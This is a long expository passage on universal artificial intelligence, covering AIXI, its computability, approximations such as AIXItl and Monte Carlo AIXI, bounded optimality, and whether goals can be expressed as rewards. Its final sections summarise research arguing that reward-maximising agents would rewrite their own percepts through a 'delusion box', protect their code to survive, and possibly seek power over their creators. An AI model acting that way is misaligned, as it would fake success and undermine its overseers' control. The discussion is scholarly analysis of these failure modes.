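$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i}w_i\,\min_{\mu\in H_i}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

When every set has exactly one member, the minimum has no effect and the formula describes an ordinary Bayesian agent such as AIXI.

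In the coin example, suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that the probability of heads lies somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4 on each toss, which is true of a fair coin. The ticket at 0.70 would lose 0.45 on average in the worst case, so the agent refuses it and avoids the first agent's losses. But it also refuses a ticket at 0.40, which would gain 0.10 on average with a fair coin, because that ticket would lose 0.15 on average in the worst case. It buys only tickets priced below 0.25. If its list of hypotheses also contained narrower ranges, it could learn which of them hold and then buy at higher prices.

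For suitable lists of hypotheses, the theory guarantees that if any hypothesis on the list is true of the environment, the agent eventually earns about as much as the best policy could secure given that hypothesis alone. This still assumes realisability, because at least one of the partial descriptions must be true. A description can also be too vague to help. If it allows that any action may end all reward, every policy has the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

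Wyeth and Hutter count Kosoy's extension of the theory to embedded agents among the more extreme departures from Hutter's framework. Yet its agent still maximises the reward it can be sure of, where AIXI maximises the reward it expects, and no evidence could show that either is the right quantity for an ignorant agent to maximise. But the knowledge the theory requires is closer to what people have. A driver, for example, can be right about how the brakes respond on a wet road without any hypothesis about what the other drivers are thinking.

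## What remains of AIXI when computation is limited?

The agents in the previous section know less than AIXI or maximise something different, but none of them has a limit on computation time. A real agent's processor performs a limited number of steps per second. Even with unlimited time, it could not compute AIXI, because no procedure that eventually stops can evaluate AIXI's formula in every case.

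It is hard to find out which programs reproduce the agent's history. A program that prints a wrong percept can be ruled out at once. But a program may go on calculating without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether such a program will ever finish. One could run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and add up the weights of those that have printed the right percepts so far. The total would rise towards ξ, but nobody could know how far below ξ it still was. If the programs found after a year put the left lever ahead by 0.02, and programs with a total weight of 0.05 are still running, the right lever may still be better.

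The earlier proof that AIXI is not a program concerned an agent that looks one cycle ahead. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a proof that also covers long horizons and holds on every reference machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run that program and give no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, but the highest reward forever after the agent first acts differently. In this environment, AIXI would learn that its policy earns nothing, so its expected reward would fall towards zero. But the environment has a fixed weight in AIXI's mixture, say 1/1,000, so the expected reward from acting differently is always at least 1/1,000 of the highest possible reward. Once AIXI expects less than that from its own policy, the policy is no longer the best one, which contradicts AIXI's definition.

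### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is limit computable if some program can give a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Harder problems need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) places the agents as follows.

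| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ in a computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable, but on some reference machines not computable |

Choosing an exactly optimal action is harder than choosing a nearly optimal one, because approximating the values of two actions more and more closely can never confirm that they are equal. Even AIμ has this problem if it can approximate the probabilities in μ to any desired precision but cannot calculate them exactly. An agent that accepts a loss of up to 0.01 can stop refining its estimates once it knows both values to within 0.005.

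Computability also depends on how value is defined. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts, which one can interpret as the end of the world. For an infinite horizon, the definition in Hutter's 2005 book counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another brings 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The second action has the higher value under that definition. Leike and Hutter show that under the 2005 definition even near-optimal behaviour is not limit computable on some reference machines. Their revised definition counts every reward received, and the results in the table use it. They state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but for the revised definition they leave a gap between what they prove sufficient and what they prove necessary.

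They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. Near-optimal AIXI meets this requirement, but the requirement is lenient because there can be no computable limit on how long the provisional answers take to settle. Such a limit would make the problem computable.

Quantum hardware would not make AIXI computable. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) rebuilds the agent with quantum programs and environments, but the mixture remains incomputable, and even calculating the state of a single environment may now be hard. Perrier calls the agent impractical to implement.

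### AIXItl

Hutter first considered simply keeping only the environments that a program of at most l bits can calculate within t steps. The agent would still have to search through every possible future. He notes that in chess it would outperform any program that searches by brute force in time t, but such programs play very poorly.

His better idea was to compare policies directly. In AIXItl, each candidate program receives the history and prints an action together with an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. Without a further condition, a useless program that always printed an enormous number would win, so Hutter requires a mathematical proof that a program's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under ξ. The algorithm runs as follows:

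1. Write out every string of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs of this kind, together with the programs they are about.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps, and set the estimate to zero if the program has not answered by then.
4. Perform the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and repeat step 3.

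Suppose that four programs print estimates of 5, 7, 3 and 9, and that their true values are 6, 7.5, 8 and 2. The last program has no valid proof, so AIXItl never runs it. Of the others, AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate, 7. The program worth 8 would have been better, but it had a valid proof only for an estimate of 3.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's reward estimates are at least as high as those of any program within its limits on program length, computation time and proof length. He notes that this guarantee excludes good programs that have no proof, or only one that is too long. He also notes that AIXItl can change programs in every cycle, so each program must be able to continue what another began, which is as difficult as taking over somebody else's game of chess. Like AIXI, AIXItl also depends on the reference machine, because its estimates are of reward under ξ.

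Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. For l = 100, that is about 10³⁰ × t, although 100 bits can hold only a dozen characters of text. If every program gets a million steps and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, one action takes about 40 billion years. The search for proofs before the first cycle takes far more computation, because a proof is usually much longer than the program it is about.

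Progress in hardware makes little difference to AIXItl because the computation it needs doubles with every bit added to l. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, l could increase by two bits each year. Hutter thought that a direct implementation would at best be possible in toy environments.

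### The Monte Carlo approximation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They gave up universality and approximated the two parts of the formula separately.

For learning, Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Such a tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. It might give the next bit a 90 per cent chance of being 1 if the last bit was 1, and otherwise use the bit before that. There are 677 trees that use at most the last four bits and 458,330 that use at most the last five. Context tree weighting combines the predictions of all trees up to a given depth, giving more weight to simpler trees. For each new bit, it needs to update only about one node per level.

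The agent cannot learn patterns that reach further back than its trees do. In the hardest test game, a version of Pacman, the trees covered 96 bits and each cycle used 26, so the agent could base its predictions on less than four cycles of history. Veness and colleagues prove that such a mixture predicts well if some model in it is close to the true environment. This condition is weaker than realisability, but no tree is guaranteed to meet it.

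The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them. In each sample, it starts from its current history and picks actions that have done well in earlier samples or that it has seldom tried. It draws percepts from its own predictions, follows a simple policy for the remaining cycles, and uses the total reward to improve its estimates of the actions it chose. After hundreds or thousands of samples, it compares the estimates for its available actions.

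One of the nine test games shows why planning matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the one with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side with a probability of 0.85. The expected reward for opening a door is −6.5 after one sound and about 6.7 after two sounds from the same side, but the agent was not told any of these numbers.

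With enough experience and search, the agent came close to optimal play in the eight games whose best policy was known.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
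| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The agent matched or beat two other general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game on which Veness and colleagues compared them. But these were small problems even in 2011, and the agent had half a million cycles of practice at noughts and crosses, which is a lot for such a simple game. It also needed help that AIXI would not. It looked only two to twelve cycles ahead, too few to discover the value of exploring, so the researchers made it act at random much of the time while it learned. They also chose the depth of the trees and the horizon separately for each game.

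### Estimating the intelligence measure

Legg and Veness used this agent in their 2011 attempt to turn the Legg–Hutter measure into a practical test. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language, let an agent interact with each one for a limited time, and averaged the rewards. Because a random generator produces a program of length ℓ with a probability of about 2 to the power −ℓ, a plain average already gives short programs the greater weight that the measure requires. With N sampled programs, the estimate is

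$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

where the hats mark estimates. The random error shrinks with the square root of N, so four times as many programs halve it. An agent that acted at random scored near zero, standard learning algorithms scored higher, and the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI came out on top.

This ranking is what most researchers would have expected, and it is some evidence that the measure orders simple agents sensibly on an ordinary reference machine. It does not justify the choice of machine, and the test excludes environments whose programs exceed its time limit.

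### Learning instead of searching

More recent approximations train an agent to produce good answers directly. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Instead of searching through all its possible later choices, it picks

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward that the agent expects if it performs a now and afterwards acts as it predicts it will. ζ stands for this prediction, a weighted mixture of policies.

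The two-button machine shows how such an agent can improve. Pressing B guarantees that every later press of A pays. Suppose the agent knows how the machine works, has three presses per round, and starts each round on a fresh machine. At first, it expects its later presses to be random. Starting with A is then worth 1.125 and starting with B only 1, so it presses A, and it keeps pressing A for the same reason. After many rounds, it has learned to predict that it will press A. Starting with A is now worth 1.5 and starting with B is worth 2, so it switches to B. It has found the best policy by comparing only its next two options at each step.

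Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. Self-AIXI's definition still contains mixtures that can't be computed, so the result shows only that learning can replace the search. With their simpler agent, the one that stayed away from the magnet, Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that are part of their world.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) approximates the mixture itself by training neural networks to predict the next symbol in the output of randomly generated programs, run on a universal machine. In the earlier example, two programs fitted the data 1111, and the one that continued with another 1 had eight times the weight of the other. In training data from such a machine, sequences that begin with 1111 would therefore continue with a 1 in eight cases out of nine.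 A network that minimises its prediction error learns to give a 1 a probability of 8/9, as Solomonoff's method does, but without running any programs when it makes the prediction.

In their experiments, larger networks came closer to this ideal, and training on random programs also helped the networks predict other kinds of sequence. The programs had to stop after a limited number of steps, so the networks learned from a limited version of the mixture. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per symbol also cannot follow every program that needs more. No theorem gives such a network the guarantees of Solomonoff's method. These networks also only predicted sequences and did not choose actions.

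### The cost of thinking

All these approximations treat AIXI as the target and limited computation as an obstacle. One can object that this is backwards, because much of what people call intelligence consists in coping with problems too large to calculate. Abstraction, remembering what matters, sensing which moves deserve attention and judging when to stop thinking all reduce the computation needed. AIXI doesn't need these abilities, because its formula doesn't penalise computation.

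Hutter gives the example of an encrypted message. Modern encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from the product takes an impractically long time. Decryption is easy for AIXI because a short program can describe the search for the two primes, and the formula doesn't account for how long that program runs. Hutter considers this separation between learning from little data and computing quickly one of his key insights, and it makes the theory so compact. But it also leaves out the computing time that makes codes hard to break.

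Hutter concedes that he may seem to have moved the AI problem to a different level. He replies that reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" is still a real result, and that a formal theory is often a great step towards a solution even if nobody can compute it. Veness and colleagues similarly compare AIXI to minimax, which defines perfect play in chess and has guided the design of chess programs. The comparison also supports the objection, because minimax did not specify which positions to examine or how to judge a position without playing it out. The programs' designers had to supply that knowledge.

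The objection also applies to AIXItl. It limits the computation of each candidate program, but running all of them takes 2ˡ times as much, and the model assumes that the environment waits until they finish. On a machine that could perform only t steps per cycle, AIXItl could not choose an action. Pei Wang goes further and makes working with insufficient resources part of the definition of intelligence.

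### Bounded optimality

Optimisation can accommodate the cost of thinking if the options are programs rather than actions. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out this proposal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). For a given machine M, they look for the program that would bring the most reward when M runs it:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in P_M}\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)\,V^{M(p)}_{\mu}$$

Here P_M is the set of programs that M can run, w(μ) is the probability of the environment μ, and M(p) is the behaviour that results when M runs p. The environment keeps changing while the program calculates, so a slow program loses reward.

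Suppose letters arrive at a sorting machine every two seconds and wait their turn. Any still waiting at the end of the day go unsorted. The designer can choose among three programs.

| Program | Seconds per letter | Accuracy | Letters sorted correctly out of 100 | The same on a machine three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| Medium | 2 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Thorough | 5 | 99% | 40 | 99 |

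The medium program is best on the original machine, and the thorough program is best on the faster one. A theory that ignored time would rank the thorough program first on both machines, but using it on the original machine would leave 60 of the 100 letters unsorted.

A program that decides for each letter how long to think also spends time on that decision. If the decision takes half a second and always selects the medium method, the machine handles only 80 letters out of 100 and sorts 72 correctly. Deciding whether the decision is worthwhile would take still more time, and so on without end. Bounded optimality stops this regress because the agent only has to run the program that is the solution to the optimisation problem, without having to find that program itself. The program may never explicitly calculate whether more thinking is worth the time.

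Finding the best program is usually too difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well in all sufficiently hard environments as the best program does on the original machine. For example, an agent that does not know its deadline can run a method for one second, then restart it with two seconds, then four, and so on, and use the latest finished result. A machine four times as fast is enough to guarantee a result as good as a single run that used all the time until the deadline on the original machine. AIXItl's known guarantee is much weaker in this respect, because the factor 2ˡ grows with the length of the programs it has to match.

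### Resource rationality in people

Psychologists apply the same idea to the human mind. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose to explain mental strategies as the best use of limited time and mental capacity. On this view, many apparent errors may be reasonable given those limits.

Edward Vul and colleagues gave an example in *One and Done?* (2014). Suppose a person decides between two options by imagining possible outcomes, each of which favours the better option 70 per cent of the time. Following the majority of three outcomes raises the accuracy from 70 to 78.4 per cent. If imagining an outcome takes a second and carrying out the decision takes another, a person who imagines one outcome makes 0.35 correct decisions per second, but imagining three reduces this to about 0.20. If carrying out the decision takes 20 seconds, imagining three is slightly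 better. Deciding quickly can therefore be the best policy for somebody with many small decisions to make.

Such explanations are easy to produce, because a researcher who is free to choose the available strategies, the resources they use and the environment can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They become informative when the researcher measures resource use separately and predicts how behaviour will change with it, as in the example for the time needed to carry out a decision.

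### What the designer has to know

Bounded optimality requires the agent to know very little. The letter-sorting machine does not need to know how often letters arrive or how fast its processor is, but its designer does. The designer must also know the probabilities of the environments the machine will face and the value of each result, and must then find the best program. Like AIμ, the designer needs to be given the probabilities, but uses them to choose among programs.

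A designer who does not know the probabilities can use the universal prior instead and look for the program for M with the highest Legg–Hutter score. If M has finite memory, there are finitely many programs, so one of them must be best. But the scores are incomputable, and which program is best again depends on the reference machine.

In practice, designers can partly replace knowledge with samples. Someone who trains a neural network to sort mail needs to collect enough letters, but does not have to write down the probabilities of different kinds of handwriting. Natural selection has worked without a designer by preserving what succeeded in past environments. Hutter points out that a robot needs some built-in abilities, because its battery may run out before it learns to recharge. He compares these abilities with the reflexes and innate behaviour of animals.

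How well a program selected in this way performs depends on how closely later conditions match those it was selected under. If letters begin to arrive every second, the medium program handles only half of them and sorts 45 out of 100 correctly, while the quick one would still sort 80 correctly. The machine can switch to the quick program only if its designer allowed for letters arriving this fast and judged the ability to switch worth the resources it requires.

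## Can every goal be written as a reward to be maximised?

Every agent described so far maximises some number, whether reward, interactivity or letters sorted correctly. Hutter's view that intelligence largely amounts to maximising a utility requires that a number can represent the goal and that an agent which maximises the number achieves the goal, but either requirement can fail.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

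In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a number can represent an agent's preferences. Their agent chooses between lotteries, each of which gives certain outcomes with certain probabilities. A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and otherwise C. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms as follows:

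1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom lets us measure the utility of an outcome by comparing it with a lottery. Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery and partial recovery to none, and we give full recovery a utility of 1 and no recovery a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and a treatment with a 70 per cent chance of full recovery and a 30 per cent chance of none, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7.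 A treatment that brings full or partial recovery with equal probability then has an expected utility of 0.85, so she should prefer it to an 80 per cent chance of full recovery and a 20 per cent chance of none, which has an expected utility of 0.8. A scale from 0 to 100 would give the same choices.

The utility only summarises preferences the agent already has. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, and it doesn't answer the separate objection that one can describe any behaviour as maximising something.

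### From utility to reward

A utility function puts a value on a whole outcome, whereas AIXI receives a reward in every cycle. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, connects the two by holding that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They note that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy defined it, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

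They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If this preference satisfies the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a cycle can simply be the amount by which that cycle changes the utility:

$$r=u(\text{history after the cycle})-u(\text{history before it})$$

Each reward can be set to the change in the utility of the agent's history. If the utility of a robot's history rises from 0 to 0.2, stays at 0.2 and then rises to 0.9, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.7, which sum to 0.9. Turning utility into rewards this way is trivial if a reward may depend on the entire history, but Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. AIXI remembers everything, and its environment can compute rewards from the whole history.

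Most practical systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. This requires a fifth axiom. Let t be one observation together with the action that follows it, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A comes afterwards. In terms of utility, the axiom says that every t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for which

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

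Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward r exists with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is a plain sum of rewards if γ is always 1, and ordinary discounting if γ is a constant below 1.

The fifth axiom allows an early event to make everything after it matter less, but not to reverse the agent's preferences about what comes next. Many ordinary preferences break this rule. For example, someone who likes variety prefers rice tomorrow if she eats pasta today, and pasta tomorrow if she eats rice today.

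### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice can define the task by specifying which policies are acceptable, by ranking policies, or by ranking courses of events of a fixed length. Either ranking may be partial. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of these three types of task, there are some tasks in some environments that no Markov reward can express.

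One of their examples has two states and two actions, which we can picture as rooms and flags. A robot walks back and forth between two rooms and shows a red or a green flag in each. Alice wants different colours in the two rooms and does not mind which room gets which. Let a be the total reward the robot collects in the left room if it always shows red there, and b the total if it always shows green. Let c and d be the corresponding totals for the right room.

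| Left room | Right room | Total reward | Acceptable to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | a + d | Yes |
| Green | Red | b + c | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + c | No |
| Green | Green | b + d | No |

Both acceptable policies would have to earn more than either of the others. The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d in total, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, for example, the other two also earn 20 in total, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of rewards for colours in rooms can therefore meet the requirement.

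The problem goes away if the reward can depend on the history. A reward of 1 whenever the colour differs from the last one expresses Alice's task exactly, and AIXI's environment can give such a reward because its program has the whole history. A reward machine can also give it, while keeping only a short record of what has happened. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many ways of stating a task, including reward machines and temporal logic. Temporal logic is a language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Both can express some rankings of policies that no Markov reward can, though Markov rewards can also express some that temporal logic cannot.

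Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Another of their tasks requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can express this requirement, because the action never affects how much reward the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies which produce the same histories serve a goal equally well. Someone might still want a train that would brake for a child on the track, even if no child ever appears. But an agent that is uncertain about its world assigns some probability to a child appearing, so a reward for braking can affect which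 policy it chooses.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that decides whether a task has a Markov reward and constructs one if it does, but the designer has to specify how the environment responds. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will act in. She would then need the knowledge that Hutter removed from the agent. A utility over histories avoids this difficulty because it gives a history the same value in every environment.

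### What memory does not repair

If AIXI's rewards may depend on the whole history, they can express any goal that satisfies the first four axioms, but no goal that violates one of them.

Completeness fails when an agent cannot compare two options. Someone may be unable to rank a career as a judge against one as a musician. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for the judge would decide it, but often it does not. Assigning each option a number cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that philosophers have called incomparable. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

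The continuity axiom fails for absolute prohibitions. If a person would refuse any risk of death for ten dollars, no probability of death would leave them indifferent between taking the gamble and declining it. A defender of the axiom can reply that people accept a small risk of death for less than ten dollars when they cross a busy road.

Limits on an average can violate independence. Suppose a haulage firm wants the highest expected income, subject to expected emissions of no more than 10 units a day. Plan A earns 5 and emits 10, while plan B earns 9 and emits 14, so the firm must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm carries out its plan or closes for the day, with no income and no emissions. Plan A then has expected income of 2.5 and expected emissions of 5, while plan B has 4.5 and 7. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers B. Adding the same chance of closing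 to both plans has reversed the firm's preference, which independence rules out.

Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), by Miura, proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of separate Markov rewards that characterises it. In the flag task, one reward could count red flags and another green ones, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least one on each reward per round trip. Bowling and colleagues note that gaining this extra power always breaks an axiom.

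Ordinary caution about risk fits the theorem. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, a guaranteed 36 has a utility of 6, while a fair coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected utility of only 5. Problems arise when an agent cares about the spread of the whole lottery, for instance by ranking lotteries by their mean minus four times their variance. A guaranteed reward of 1 then scores 1, and an equal chance of 1 or 2 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent takes the guaranteed reward. But the preference reverses if a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets its chosen lottery or a reward of 3. Choosing the guaranteed reward now gives an equal chance of 1 or 3, which scores −2, while choosing the other lottery scores −0.5. Because of this reversal, no utility over histories can represent the agent's preferences.

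Memory still helps such an agent in some problems. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward leads to this policy. They attribute this to the fifth axiom, and they restore the policy by adding the first reward to the state. A history-dependent reward for choosing the opposite number would also work, but somebody would first have to work out the best policy, which the agent was supposed to do.

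One defence of the axioms is that goals which violate them are unreasonable. The variance-averse agent prefers a certain 1 to a lottery that never gives less than 1 and sometimes gives 2, which hardly seems sensible. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it. Their theorem covers goals that satisfy the axioms. It does not prove that every goal worth having satisfies them, and the haulage firm's limit on emissions seems reasonable.

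### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, which concerns only how to state goals. It proposes that intelligence and all its abilities arise in the service of maximising reward, and that almost any reward would produce them in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and found a company.

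On this view, general intelligence needs only one reward in one complex environment, while the Legg–Hutter measure averages over all computable environments. Silver and colleagues describe Hutter's framework as theoretical and incomputable, and present theirs as a practical formulation for a given environment. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would in practice acquire these abilities. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received rewards only for winning and losing at Go and discovered openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take.

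A review in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objects that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is fair for part of the argument. If collecting the most pebbles requires language, then the best pebble collector has language, but this follows from the description of the environment. On the two-lever machine, maximising reward takes only one experiment and a little arithmetic. "Rich" environments are those that demand many abilities, so the environment explains an agent's abilities at least as much as the reward does. The conjecture about learning, however, is an empirical claim. An agent can fail to reach the best policy because the first steps towards it earn no reward. A pebble collector, for example, could keep picking up stones on the nearest beach indefinitely.

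In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already argued that their position differs from behaviourism because their agents can build and use internal states. That answers the objection about method, but it doesn't show that reward best explains what people do.

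*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives or particular attitudes to risk as special cases of maximising one expected sum, so a solution to the general problem would also solve them. The haulage firm is a counterexample, because its aim is not a case of maximising such a sum.

The success of current AI systems cannot show whether reward alone would have been enough, because they are trained with a mixture of two methods. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that frontier systems are now trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Silver and colleagues deny that imitating human data could be enough for an intelligence that pursues non-human goals in non-human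 environments.

### The delusion box

Even when a reward represents a goal perfectly, an agent can maximise the reward signal without achieving the goal. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) illustrates this with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box initially passes every percept on unchanged, but in each cycle the agent can give it a small program that rewrites the percept before it arrives. The paper then compares four agents built on AIXI's formula.

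| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its percepts | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Reaching, as soon as possible, observations that count as success | Produces those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | The weight of the hypotheses it rules out | Does not use it constantly |

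The reinforcement learner need not even be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, for honest work in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Working honestly is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

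$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings 0.5, a probability just above 2/3 is enough. For the goal seeker, a much lower probability can be enough. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success, so if the real task takes ten cycles and the agent can fake success in one, any probability above 1/512 is enough.

These agents all calculate correctly. Complete knowledge would make matters worse, since AIμ knows what the box does and would use it from the first cycle if it would get less than the maximum reward without it. Sutton and Barto's rule that the reward belongs to the environment doesn't prevent this, because an agent that can affect the environment may be able to affect the part that computes the reward. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Wyeth and Hutter add that maximising reward would arguably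 lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. They present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems, and the result about the knowledge seeker strictly applies to a version that already knows its environment.

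### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge seeker gains nothing from percepts it has written itself, because they rule out no hypotheses about the world beyond the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would not deceive itself, but it would clean a kitchen only if cleaning gave it new information.

An agent that seeks knowledge also needs the right definition of knowledge. Leike distinguishes an entropy-seeking agent, which looks for percepts that its mixture considers improbable, from an information-seeking agent, which looks for percepts that change the probabilities of its hypotheses. The two are the same if every hypothesis is deterministic, but if chance is involved, noise can distract the entropy-seeking agent. For example, the two-lever machine, whose right lever gives a reward with probability 1/3, could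 also have a button that shows the result of a fair coin toss. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while the first pull of the right lever has about 0.92 bits, so the entropy-seeking agent presses the button forever. The information-seeking agent pulls the lever, because it is already certain that the coin is fair and a toss wouldn't change the probabilities of its hypotheses.

Neither agent has to give up reward to explore, because exploring is its whole task. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both are strongly asymptotically optimal, by their own standards of value, in all deterministic computable environments. No deterministic agent that maximises reward can achieve this.

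### Utilities over histories

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that it can pursue many more aims, including those of the knowledge seekers. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility u for each history, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under ξ. Percepts then don't have to contain a reward.

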